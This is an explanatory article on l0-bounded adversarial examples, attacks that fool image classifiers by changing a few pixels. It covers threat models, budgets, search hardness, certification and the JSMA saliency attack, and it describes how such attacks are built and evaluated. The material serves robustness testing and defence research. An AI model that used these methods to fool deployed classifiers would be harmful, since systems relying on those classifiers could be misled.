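# l0-bounded adversarial examples: attacks that change at most k components of an input

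## What an attack on k components is

An l0-bounded adversarial example is an input that differs from an ordinary one in at most k places and that a machine-learning classifier gets wrong. The input is often a photograph and the places are its pixels. The attacker chooses which pixels to change and may give each any colour the image format allows, so a pixel can go from black to bright yellow, but every other pixel must stay unchanged. The name comes from the l0 "norm", which is the number of non-zero entries in a list.

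The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies these attacks as evasion, in which the attacker alters the inputs a trained model receives in use but not the model itself. Researchers showed evasion against linear spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to produce adversarial examples for neural networks. Much of the work since then has limited the size of the changes instead of their number. A limit on the number suits other situations, such as broken pixels on a screen or stickers on a road sign (Zhong and Liu, 2024, *Sparse-PGD*), and malware detection, where the attacker can alter only a few features of the input (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022, *Sparse-RS*).

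### Images, scores and gradients

A computer holds an image as a list of numbers, and each number is a component. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 x 32 = 1,024 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue channel value, so each image has 3,072 components. Image files usually store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1, which is then the allowed range.

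A classifier turns the list into one raw score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. A final step usually converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, without changing their order. An attacker cares about the margin, which is the logit of the true class minus the highest logit among the other classes. The prediction is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative.

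The gradient of a score with respect to the input is another list of 3,072 numbers, one for each component. Each entry is the rate at which the score changes when that component changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If the entry is −3, raising the component by 0.01 lowers the score by about 0.03. An attack that can change at most k components often moves a component across its whole allowed range, and a neural network's gradient at the starting point can be a poor guide to the effect of such a large change.

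### Two ways to pose the problem

Let x be the original input, y its true label and δ the list of changes, so the attacked input is x + δ. The l0 count of δ is the number of its non-zero entries, which is the number of components the attack changes. It is not a true norm, because doubling every entry of δ would double a norm but leaves the count the same.

A fixed-budget attack receives a budget k and looks for any error within it:

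Given an input x with label y, an attack on k components looks for a change δ with at most k nonzero components such that every xᵢ + δᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and the label of x + δ is not y.

A minimum-change attack has no budget and looks for the fewest changes that work:

The attack minimises the number of nonzero components in δ, while keeping every xᵢ + δᵢ between 0 and 1 and ensuring that the label of x + δ is not y.

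*σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) starts from the minimum-change form, while Zhong and Liu start from the fixed-budget form, which they write as maximising the model's loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse) over all changes within the budget.

An exact solver for either form would also solve the other. A solver that can decide whether an error exists within k changes can be run for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the first k that gives a yes is the minimum. Conversely, knowing the minimum answers the question for every k. Real attacks are not exact, and the choice of form affects how they behave. The random search of Croce and colleagues uses its full budget of k changes from the start, on the intuition that larger changes reach an error sooner. The attack of Cinà and colleagues keeps trimming its changes after it has found an error, but trimming may not reach the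 true minimum. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes an attack that removes pixels one after another from the set it changes, and ends with a set that is "minimal (but possibly not minimum)", meaning that the procedure finds nothing more to remove but a smaller set may exist elsewhere in the image.

For colour images, a pixel budget counts each changed pixel once, however many of its three channels change, while a feature budget counts each changed channel value separately. The counts below are of pixels.

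### Five components by hand

Take an input with five components, x = (0.9, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.3), and a model with two classes, A and B. Let the margin of A over B be a linear score:

> s = 2x₁ + 4x₂ − x₃ + x₄ − 3x₅ + 0.2

For this input, s = 1.8 + 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.9 + 0.2 = 2.0. The score is positive, so the model answers A, which is correct. The attacker can change one component (k = 1) and wants s below zero. To lower s as much as possible, the attacker would set a component with a positive weight to 0 or one with a negative weight to 1.

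| Component | Value | Weight | Most harmful value | Fall in s | s afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.3 | −3 | 1 | 2.1 | −0.1 |

Raising component 5 from 0.3 to 1 flips the label, and no other single change does. The gradient of a linear score is its list of weights, and component 2 has the largest weight, but it can fall by only 0.2 before reaching the bottom of its range. To choose which component to change, an attacker therefore has to multiply each weight by how far its component can move.

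If the constant rises from 0.2 to 1.2, s starts at 3.0 and no single change is enough. The two largest falls, from components 5 and 1, add up to 3.9 and bring s to −0.9, so the minimum is two changes. For any linear score and any budget k, the largest possible total fall is the sum of the k largest falls that individual components can cause. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule as a building block in robustness proofs, and *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives its counterpart for binary inputs.

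The recipe fails for a neural network because the input components interact. Suppose the score is 1 − 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and both components start at 0. Setting either one to 1 leaves the score at 1, but setting both to 1 lowers it to −1 and flips the label. The gradient at the starting point is zero for both components, so neither the gradient nor testing one component at a time shows that changing both would flip the label.

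### Goals, access and measures

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, of which a ten-class model has nine for each input. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label that the attacker picked beforehand. Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so the minimum number of changes needed to reach a chosen label is at least the minimum needed to cause an error of any kind.

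Attacks also differ in what they get to see. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, sort them by the information they use:

- A white-box attack sees the inside of the model, including its gradients. Brendel and colleagues prefer the term "gradient-based".
- A score-based attack submits inputs and sees the scores that come back, either logits or probabilities.
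- A decision-based attack submits inputs and sees only the predicted label.

In the five-component model with s = 3.0, a white-box attacker reads the weights and needs no trials. A score-based attacker can set each component to 0 and then to 1, which takes ten trials, note how far the score falls each time, and combine the two changes that lower it most. A decision-based attacker who makes the same ten trials gets the answer A every time and doesn't learn which components came close to changing the answer. They must then try changing two components at once, and there are ten pairs with four combinations of extreme values each.

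NIST's use of "black-box" covers both attackers who can query a model for labels and those who can query it for confidence scores, so a claim of black-box robustness should state which the attacker received. Worst-case testing usually assumes white-box access. An attacker with full access can also ignore the gradients and run a score-based attack, so a thorough white-box test includes these attacks.

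Two measures summarize an attack's results on a test set. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack, and robust error is 100% minus that. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack causes an error. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and the attack causes errors on 720 of those. The model still classifies 180 images correctly, so robust accuracy is 18% and robust error is 82%. The success rate is 80% if the tester attacks only the 900 images the model classified correctly, and 82% if the 100 original mistakes also count as successes.

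Papers differ in how they treat inputs that the model already gets wrong. Croce and colleagues compute success rates only over images that the model classified correctly before the attack, and use robust error to measure a model's robustness. In the formulation of Cinà and colleagues, an input that the model already gets wrong has a solution with zero changes, so it would count as a success at every budget if the tester left it in. They report the success rate at a given k as the share of inputs for which the attack found an error with at most k changes, so one run of a minimum-change attack gives results for every budget.

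Both measures depend on the attack as well as the model. A weak attack makes robust accuracy look too high, so the measured value is an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the best possible attack.

### Why the search is hard

An attack has to determine both which components to change and what values to give them. Croce and colleagues represent these as separate variables, a set of components and a list of new values. Zhong and Liu write the change as a product of a mask of zeros and ones, which marks the components to change, and an array of magnitudes.

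Values alone are manageable. Once someone has fixed the positions, each value can move freely within its allowed range, and gradient methods handle limits of that kind well. The trouble is the number of position sets. In a 1,024-pixel image there are

- 1,024 sets for k = 1,
- 1,024 x 1,023 / 2 = 523,776 sets for k = 2,
- about 2.2 x 10⁴⁸ sets for k = 24.

Croce and colleagues use a budget of 24 pixels on CIFAR-10, which is only 2.3% of the image. Checking every possible set of 24 pixel positions, at a billion sets per second, would take about 7 x 10³¹ years. Even k = 1 allows roughly 17 billion different changes, since each pixel, with 256 levels per channel, has about 16.8 million possible colours.

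Gradient methods cannot simply move from one set of changed components to another. With k = 1, an attack may change only component 1 or only component 5, but the point halfway between two such attacks changes both and exceeds the limit. The set of allowed attacks is therefore non-convex. Zhong and Liu report that an earlier method, which takes a gradient step and then cuts the result back to k pixels, is very likely to get stuck at a local optimum, a point that is best only among its neighbours.

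Barceló and colleagues studied networks of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, on inputs of zeros and ones. They proved that deciding whether flipping at most k components of the input can change the output is NP-complete. Under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no algorithm can decide this for every network, input and budget in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. *SparseFool* (2018) notes the practical consequence that attacks minimising the number of changed pixels have no general guarantee of reaching the true minimum.

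This hardness result concerns the worst case over all instances and implies little about any single image. If an attack finds an error within the budget, it proves that one exists for that image, and anyone can confirm this by counting the changes and running the model once. Hardness in general therefore offers a classifier no protection, because an attacker needs only a set of positions that works and does not need the smallest one.

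Proving that no attack exists is harder than finding one, because every set of k positions has to be ruled out. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) notes that this can in theory be done with one check for each set of pixels, and reduces the number of checks by covering many small sets with a larger one. A 784-pixel image has about 2.4 x 10¹² sets of five pixels, yet Deng and colleagues proved robustness to changes in up to five pixels for 87.2% of their candidate cases on fully connected networks, in 75 seconds on average. Those networks classified small benchmark images, and the result does not carry over to large models, but it shows that an exact answer for a given input can be feasible even though the problem is NP-hard.

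### When the attacks appeared

Papernot and colleagues published the saliency-map attack, which ranks components by their derivatives, in 2016. Su and colleagues followed in 2017 with the one-pixel attack, which *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) cites as the extreme case of a sparse change. Croce and colleagues first released their random search in 2020, and the conference version appeared in 2022. Newer gradient methods appeared in 2024, including those of Cinà and colleagues and of Zhong and Liu. *USAD* (2026), a study of how to detect adversarial inputs, uses Zhong and Liu's attack as its l0 test, with budgets from 10 to 100 pixels.

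## Fixing the rules: what may change, how much and how often

A claim that a classifier withstands 20 changes is incomplete unless the tester specifies whether the 20 are pixels or channel values, how far each may move, and whether the attacker may choose their positions. These rules determine which inputs an attack may try, so figures obtained under different rules measure different things.

### Pixels or channel values

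Under a pixel budget of 20, the attacker may rewrite the red, green and blue values of 20 pixels, which makes 60 channel values. Under a feature budget of 20, they may rewrite only 20 channel values, spread over anything from 7 to 20 pixels. With x for the original image, y for the attacked one, i for the pixel and j for the channel, the two counts are

> pixel count = Σᵢ maxⱼ 1[yᵢⱼ ≠ xᵢⱼ]
>
> feature count = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[yᵢⱼ ≠ xᵢⱼ]

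where 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, use the pixel count. On greyscale images the two counts coincide.

Croce and colleagues call the two budgets "not directly comparable". They ran their random search with k = 24 on two CIFAR-10 networks that had learned from attacked images during training. One had trained on attacks with an l2 limit and the other on attacks with an l1 limit, which are limits on the total size of the changes (defined below). The robust errors were:

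| Network | 24 pixels | 24 channel values |
|---|---|---|
| l2 training | 85.7% | 63.4% |
| l1 training | 81.0% | 38.3% |

The l1-trained network looks slightly better if the tester counts pixels, and 25 points better if the tester counts channel values. Readers can't tell how far apart two models are without knowing which of these a paper counted.

Some results carry over between pixel and channel-value budgets. An attack that changes 20 channel values touches at most 20 pixels, so a classifier that no 20-pixel attack can fool is also safe against any 20 channel-value changes. Likewise, safety against any 60 channel-value changes implies safety against any 20-pixel change, since each pixel has three channels. But a budget of 60 channel values allows more attacks than a budget of 20 pixels, because the values may lie in 60 different pixels, so multiplying a pixel budget by three gives a bound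 rather than an equivalent budget. These implications hold for true robustness, but measured figures can violate them when an attack misses adversarial examples that exist.

### The allowed range

The largest change to a component in either direction sets it to 0 or 1, so a pixel with three colour channels has eight extreme colours. The random search of Croce and colleagues tries only these eight. An ordinary image file can also store them exactly. An attack that uses values in between should round them to values the file can store, then run the model again before counting a success.

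If component values have no fixed range, limiting the number of changes restricts an attacker very little. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations*, give the example of a linear classifier whose inputs lie between −1 and 1. Each of its d weights is at most 1/√d in size, and its score on the input is at least 1. To change the classification by altering only a few components, an attacker has to move at least one of them by an amount on the order of √d, which takes it outside the range when d is large.

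For d = 3,072, the largest possible weight is about 0.018. An attacker who ignores the allowed range can bring the score down from 1 to 0 by changing one component, but has to move it by at least 55. The range is only 2 wide, so an attacker who stays within it lowers the score by at most 0.036 per change and needs at least 28 changes.

### The value of k

Published budgets cover very different shares of the image. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, while researchers usually resize ImageNet photographs to 224 x 224 pixels.

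| Data set | Pixels | Channel values | Pixel budget | Share of pixels | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 784 | 15 | 1.9% | Croce and Hein (2019) |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 3,072 | 10 | 1.0% | Croce and Hein (2019) |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 3,072 | 24 | 2.3% | Croce and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 50,176 | 150,528 | 50 | 0.1% | Croce and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 50,176 | 150,528 | 150 | 0.3% | Croce and colleagues |

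Budgets set as a percentage of the image don't transfer well between data sets. On CIFAR-10, 24 pixels are 2.3% of the image. The same percentage on ImageNet is 1,176 pixels, but Croce and colleagues reached robust errors of 98.2% and 95.8% on two ordinary ImageNet networks by changing only 50. A budget at which nearly every model fails can't be used to tell good defences from bad ones.

The application sometimes determines k, for instance when a camera's maker tolerates a known number of dead pixels. Otherwise, the tester should report results for several values of k, which a minimum-change attack can help to choose. In tests by Croce and Hein, the median number of pixels their search had to change was 7 on an MNIST network and 2 on a CIFAR-10 network, so a CIFAR-10 test that began at k = 10 would have missed most of the decline in accuracy.

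### Free positions, patches and frames

An l0-bounded attacker can scatter the changes anywhere, but two related threat models restrict their layout. In a patch attack, all changes lie inside one block, such as a square, and the attacker usually chooses where to put it. In a frame attack, the changes fill a border around the image, so the attacker chooses only their values.

Croce and colleagues tested patches of 20 x 20 pixels and frames 2 pixels wide along the image edge on ImageNet. The patch covers 400 pixels, or 0.8% of the image, and the frame covers 1,776, or 3.5%. Both contain many more pixels than the budgets of 50 and 150 for attacks that can change pixels anywhere, but the attacker has far fewer layouts to choose from. A 20 x 20 square fits into the image in 205 x 205 = 42,025 places, whereas there are about 3 x 10¹⁷⁰ ways to choose 50 pixels freely. Having so few possible positions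 also makes it simpler to prove robustness against patches.

A 20 x 20 patch changes at most 400 pixels, so a classifier that is safe against any change to 400 pixels is also safe against the patch. Nobody tests with a budget that large, because ordinary models fail at much smaller ones. At realistic sizes, passing one test doesn't show that a classifier would pass the other. It may withstand changes to any 50 pixels and still be fooled by a 20 x 20 patch, or the reverse.

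The tester can confine the changes to a patch, which better models a sticker, or let the changed pixels scatter, which better models sensor faults. The tester can also bar the attacker from part of the image. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, allow for this by specifying which pixels the attacker may change and treating the rest as constants. A universal patch must also work, unchanged, on many images that the attacker has not seen.

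A statement of these choices might read: "untargeted attack, at most 24 of 1,024 pixels, free positions, each channel of a changed pixel anywhere from 0 to 1." The statement should also specify the attacker's access to the model.

### Limits on the size of the changes

*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives the usual size limits for CIFAR-10, and the table lists them beside an l0 budget. The last column describes the allowed changes for an input with only three components, ignoring the allowed range of component values.

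| Limit | What it restricts | Usual value | Shape in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | the largest single change | 8/255 | a cube |
| l2 | the square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.5 | a round ball |
| l1 | the sum of the absolute changes | 12 | an octahedron |
| l0 | the number of changes | 24 pixels, for example | k = 1: three crossing lines; k = 2: three crossing planes |

The cube, the ball and the octahedron are solid, so an attack can change every component at once. If it spreads the changes evenly over 3,072 channel values, each value can change by up to 0.009 under the l2 limit of 0.5, or 2.3 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. Under the l1 limit of 12, each can change by up to 0.0039, or just under one step. An image can therefore meet the l1 limit with nearly every value off by one step, even though its l0 count is then near the maximum.

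In the other direction, moving a single channel value from 0 to 1 breaks the l∞ and l2 limits but uses only a twelfth of the l1 limit. An attacker who can change 24 pixels freely can make changes with a total absolute size of up to 72, six times the l1 limit. The l0 set therefore neither contains the other sets nor fits inside them, since it allows much larger changes to a few pixels but excludes any change that affects more than 24.

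### The shape of the l0 set and its convex hull

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The cube, the ball and the octahedron are convex. The l0 set consists of flat pieces, one for each choice of k positions, that all meet at the original input. It is not convex, because points between two pieces usually change more than k components, as in the earlier example with k = 1.

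The convex hull of the l0 set is the smallest convex set that contains it. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen describe its exact shape using the distance each component has moved, as a share of the distance available in that direction. A value that falls from 0.8 to 0.4 has moved half of the way to 0, so its share is 0.5. A rise from 0.8 to 0.9 also has a share of 0.5, because only 0.2 was available. The hull consists of all inputs within the allowed range whose shares add up to at most k. A colour pixel contributes only the largest share among its channels.

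This condition resembles an l1 limit. In an entirely black image, every component can rise by at most 1, so each share equals the change itself. The hull is then the l1 ball of radius k with every change capped at 1. Without the cap, the ball also contains points where one component has moved by k, far outside the allowed range. If the components start anywhere other than the edge or the centre of the range, the ball has to be stretched by a different amount in each direction before capping it gives the hull.

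The cap matters even for a linear score. In the five-component model from the previous section, the individual components can lower the score by at most 2.1, 1.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. Suppose the score starts at 4.0 and k = 2.

- Over the hull, the worst fall is the sum of the two largest, 3.9, which leaves 0.1 and proves the prediction safe.
- Over the stretched l1 ball without the cap, the worst fall is twice the largest, 4.2, so the proof fails.
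- Over the whole allowed range without any budget, the worst fall is 5.8, and the proof fails again.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen show that the hull and the stretched ball have almost the same volume when the input has many components. The few sharp corners that the cap removes take up little space, but a linear score reaches its extremes at those corners.

The hull is still much larger than the l0 set. With k = 24 on a CIFAR-10 image, the hull includes images in which each of the 1,024 pixels has moved 2.3% of the way to an extreme colour. A neural network that classifies every point in the hull correctly is l0-robust, but a network that misclassifies some of these images might still withstand every 24-pixel attack.

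### Attacks with an l1 limit need not be sparse

Many researchers treat l1 attacks as sparse attacks, meaning attacks that change few components, because l1 resembles l0. SparseFool and the elastic-net attack, for example, use the l1 norm as a stand-in for the number of changed components. This is reasonable because an attacker who wants to lower a linear score under an l1 limit, and can ignore the allowed range, does best by putting the whole change on the component with the largest weight.

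The allowed range already weakens the argument, because no component of an image can move by 12. The attacker has to push the component with the steepest gradient to the end of its range, then the next, and so on until the total change reaches the limit. Croce and Hein (2021) calculated how many components this takes if the starting values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected number is somewhat more than twice the limit, so a limit of 12 means changing more than 24 channel values on average. That is still sparse, but the calculation describes a single best step on a linear score. Their attack on real networks starts with steps that change a fifth of all components, and later steps change fewer.

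Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether l1 attacks depend on large changes to individual channel values. They kept the l1 limit, added a cap on how far any one value could move, and tightened the cap step by step. Across 18 combinations of attack, ordinarily trained model and data set, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their original success rate under caps of 32/255 or less.

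The changes also spread out under the caps. Shirian and colleagues measured this with the effective support, which is the squared sum of the absolute changes divided by the sum of the squared changes. It equals k for k changes of equal size, and adding many tiny changes barely raises it. Its median nearly tripled.

On one of the CIFAR-100 networks, an attack with an l1 limit of 4 and a cap of 2/255 had to change at least 510 channel values, about a sixth of the image, to use its whole l1 budget. It succeeded on 98.3% of images, against 97.4% without the cap. A tighter rule can't make the best possible attack stronger, so the small gain comes from how the attack searches. Tolerance for caps varied widely between attacks and models, and models trained on attacked images responded less uniformly. The study establishes that attacks under an l1 limit often don't need a few large changes to succeed,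 but not that attacks making few changes would fail.

In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) varied the norm used to limit the attack. The lp norm raises each absolute change to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root, so p = 1 and p = 2 give the l1 and l2 norms. The researchers tried values of p from 1 to 2 on nine image classifiers and four data sets, and set the limit for each p so that accuracy fell to a third of its normal level. The attacks therefore did equal damage but could distribute the changes differently.

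Sparsity peaked at around p = 1.3, not at p = 1, but this is weak evidence about the norms themselves. The sparsity measures give high scores to changes that concentrate most of their size in a few components, and they largely ignore tiny changes elsewhere. Duhme and colleagues also used one algorithm for p = 1 and another for every higher value, and they consider this switch the main reason for the odd pattern.

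Their plain count of changed pixels is more useful to an l0 tester. Attacks with p near 1 changed a high percentage of the pixels, and almost all of them on models that had undergone adversarial training (training on attacked inputs). To report an l0 result from an l1 attack, a tester has to count the changed components in each output and discard any output with more than k changed components. If few outputs remain, the attack was unsuitable and the model's l0 robustness is still unknown.

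### Two linear models with 3,072 weights

If a model's score is linear, we can calculate the exact effect of each limit. Take two such models for CIFAR-10 images. In the *spread* model, each of the 3,072 weights is 0.01. In the *concentrated* model, 24 weights are 0.5 and the rest are zero. Suppose every input component can move far enough in the harmful direction.

An l∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every component, so the score shifts by 8/255 times the sum of the weights. The shift is 30.72 x 8/255 = 0.96 for the spread model and 12 x 8/255 = 0.38 for the concentrated one. With 24 free changes of size 1, the attacker changes the components with the 24 largest weights, which add up to 0.24 in the spread model and 12 in the concentrated model. The other limits work out as follows.

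| Limit | Spread model | Concentrated model |
|---|---|---|
| l∞, 8/255 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| l2, 0.5 | 0.28 | 1.22 |
| l1, 12 | 0.12 | 6 |
| l0, 24 channel values | 0.24 | 12 |
| l0, 24 pixels | 0.72 | 12 |

Suppose both models classify an image correctly with a margin of 0.45. The spread model withstands 24 changed channel values but fails under the l∞ limit. The concentrated model withstands the l∞ limit but fails if the attacker changes one component with a weight of 0.5. A model can therefore be safe under either limit and still fail under the other. The spread model also fails when the attacker changes 24 pixels, because those pixels cover 72 weights instead of 24.

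Trained networks can behave in the same way. Croce and Hein (2019) attacked MNIST networks by changing up to 15 pixels and tested each network on 500 images. Under the strongest of four attacks, robust accuracy was 3.6% for an ordinary network and 0.0% for one trained to resist l∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10 with 10 pixels, l∞ training raised robust accuracy from 2.2% to 10.8%, but most images remained vulnerable.

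### Why a few changes can be enough

The concentrated model fails because it relies on a few components. Researchers have also tried to explain why a few changes might fool almost any classifier, and two arguments concern the l0 count directly.

Theorem 3 of *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* uses the geometry of high-dimensional space. It makes these assumptions:

- Inputs have n components between 0 and 1, so they fill a cube of volume 1.
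- The images of class c follow a probability density that never exceeds a finite number U. The smallest possible U is 1, which means that all points of the cube are equally likely.
- The classifier gives every point of the cube a label, and the points it labels c fill at most half of the volume.

Draw a random image from class c. With a probability of at least

> 1 − 2U·exp(−k²/n)

the classifier either gets the image wrong already or does so after at most k changes within the allowed range.

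The proof starts from the points with other labels, which fill at least half of the cube. By a known result in geometry, the points more than k changes away from a set that large have a total volume of at most 2·exp(−k²/n). Only images among these points are safe. Since the density is at most U, the chance of drawing a safe image is at most 2U·exp(−k²/n).

For n = 3,072 and U = 1, the formula guarantees that 99% of images are vulnerable at k = 128, which is 4% of the components. The required k grows with the square root of n, so the required share of components falls as images get larger, to 0.6% at n = 150,528.

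Real images, however, are far from evenly spread. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and photographs of a given object occupy a tiny part of the cube, which makes U enormous. If we assume only that each component of a class stays within one half of its range, U is 2³⁰⁷², and the formula guarantees nothing until k reaches 2,559 of the 3,072 components. If the images lie on a surface with no volume, U is infinite. Even in the best case of U = 1, the formula guarantees nothing at k = 24, so the theorem can't explain the success of attacks at that budget. It also covers only untargeted attacks and does not require the changed image to look like class c to a person.

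The paper's experiments, which used l2 attacks, support the idea that concentration matters more than the number of components. CIFAR-10 images and MNIST digits enlarged to 56 x 56 pixels have about the same number of components, but the CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool. The digit images are simpler and more alike, so their U is larger.

Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, start from the structure of the network instead of the data. They consider networks of ReLU units, which are linear within each of many regions of the input space. For a network with m classes, they argue that changing about m components should be enough to reach any chosen label. The argument runs as follows:

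1. Take the original input x and any input y that the network assigns to the target class. As one moves in a straight line from x to y, the m output scores follow a path made of straight segments.
2. Choose m components of x and freeze all the others. Within one linear region, an m x m matrix describes how small changes in the chosen components alter the m scores.
3. If this matrix has an inverse, solve for the changes that move the scores along the path. At the border of the region the matrix changes, so solve again with the new one.
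4. Continue until the scores equal those of y. The procedure may take very many steps, but it always adjusts the same m components, so the l0 count never exceeds m.

The last step depends on a property unique to the l0 count. Many small steps in the same components add up to a large distance under l1 or l2 without increasing the number of changed components. Step 3 can get stuck if the new matrix sends the search straight back across the border. One extra component provides a way around this, so the prediction is m + 1.

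Shamir and colleagues tested it on an MNIST network with one hidden layer. Changing the same 11 pixels in different ways turned a 7 into each of the other nine digits, and their algorithm found no solution with 10 pixels. These targeted attacks changed fewer pixels than the 28 (the square root of 784) that the theorem above would suggest.

The argument lets components take any real value, so, as Shamir and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't apply directly to images, whose values are bounded. They left open how many more components an attacker would need to change to keep every value within bounds. Daniely and Schacham raise the same objection, and their linear example shows how far outside the range a solution with few changes may lie. The argument also doesn't rule out a search that takes ever smaller steps and never reaches a solution, and the experiment showed only one digit on one small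 network.

That gap affects what to expect from defences. Shamir and colleagues predict that adversarial training won't remove adversarial examples that change few components, because it alters neither the number of classes nor the network's piecewise linear structure. Croce and Hein (2019) confined values to the allowed range and found that training on l0 attacks raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 2.2% to 46.0% against attacks that change up to 10 pixels. Later attacks could lower the 46.0%, but the theory gives no reason to expect it to fall to zero.

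Neither argument explains why such small budgets work on real images. The simplest partial explanation is that one component crossing its full range moves about as far as 32 components moving by 8/255 each do in total, and the attacker can choose the components to which the model responds most. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) later proposed, in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, that training first brings the boundary between classes very close to the natural images and then bends it slightly around each training example. Their theory mainly addresses why changes can be so small in size, rather than why they can be so few.

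### Does it matter that people can see the changes?

A common objection to l0 attacks is that large changes to pixels are easy to see. Croce and Hein (2019) accept this about their own attack. In one of their examples, only 0.04% of the pixels are changed, but they stand out because their colours don't match the surroundings. The attack may fail if a person checks each image or a filter removes isolated bright dots.

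Croce and colleagues reply that the changes are visible but do not change the image's meaning. A person still recognises a dog in a photograph with a few coloured dots on it, so a classifier that labels it a truck has made a mistake. Visibility matters only if someone would notice the changes and act on them. Many systems classify images without human review, and people routinely ignore dirt and stickers on real objects.

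Limiting the size of changes doesn't guarantee that they are invisible either. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* shows a picture of an ox where an l∞ attack visibly disturbs the smooth sky, while the changes from an attack on a small subset of pixels are hard to see in the grass.

The definition of an l0 attack doesn't require the changed input to keep its original meaning. A few dark pixels across the top of an open handwritten 4 can make it a 9 to human readers too, in which case the classifier's new label is correct. The risk is greatest for small, simple images and large k. Testers should check that people still give the original label to a sample of successful attacks at the largest k. If they don't, the robust accuracy at that k understates the model's performance.

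### Capping the size of each change as well

Croce and Hein (2019) proposed a stricter threat model for cases where visibility matters. The attacker may still change at most k pixels, but the model also caps the size of each change. A simple version applies the same cap to every pixel, such as 0.1 per channel on CIFAR-10. Changes of that size can still be visible against a plain background, so Croce and Hein also calculated a separate cap for each pixel based on its surroundings.

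For each channel, their calculation takes the standard deviation of the values of a pixel and its two horizontal neighbours, then does the same with its two vertical neighbours. σ is the square root of the smaller standard deviation. The new value must lie between (1 − κσ) and (1 + κσ) times the old one, where κ is a constant that the tester sets. With κ = 0.4, a channel value of 0.5 and a smaller standard deviation of 0.04, σ is 0.2 and the value can move only between 0.46 and 0.54. If the colour does not vary in either one of the directions, the pixel cannot change. This protects flat areas and straight horizontal or vertical edges, where people would notice a change most easily.

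The cap makes the attacker's task much harder. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 27.6% against 100 capped pixels, compared with 2.2% against 10 free ones. The cap can also reverse the ranking of two models. The MNIST network with l∞ training did worse than the ordinary network against 15 free pixels, but against 50 capped pixels it had a robust accuracy of 88.2%, compared with 49.2% for the ordinary network.

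Every capped attack is also a valid l0 attack with the same k, so an error under the cap also counts as an error without it. But a model that is robust under the cap may still fail when the cap is removed, so a paper that reports only capped results has not tested l0 robustness as defined here.

The attack also has to apply the cap during its search. Shirian and colleagues compared this with running an uncapped l1 attack and trimming its changes afterwards, and the trimmed version's success rate fell by up to 88 percentage points. A tester who trims finished attacks could therefore wrongly conclude that a model is robust.

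## Saliency-map attacks: choosing components by their derivatives

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), a white-box, targeted attack. JSMA ranks input components by the network's derivatives and repeatedly changes the two most promising ones until the label flips. On colour images it counts each channel value separately, so its limit is a feature budget.

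### The Jacobian and the saliency score

The Jacobian is the table of all derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs. For an MNIST classifier with 784 pixels and ten classes it has 7,840 entries, and the entry for pixel i and class j is the rate at which the score Fⱼ changes as pixel i changes. JSMA condenses these entries into two numbers per component. For the target class t they are

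> aᵢ = ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ
>
> bᵢ = Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ

so aᵢ describes the effect on the target's score and bᵢ the combined effect on all the other scores. A component is worth increasing if the target rises and the others fall. Its saliency is

> S⁺ᵢ = 0 if aᵢ < 0 or bᵢ > 0, and otherwise aᵢ·|bᵢ|

For decreasing a component, the signs swap:

> S⁻ᵢ = 0 if aᵢ > 0 or bᵢ < 0, and otherwise |aᵢ|·bᵢ

Papernot and colleagues take the derivatives of the logits rather than the probabilities, because the softmax (the final step that turns logits into probabilities) produces extreme derivative values. With logits, bᵢ no longer has to equal −aᵢ. That equality always holds for probabilities because they add up to one, but logits have no fixed sum, so a pixel that raises the target's logit may raise the others too.

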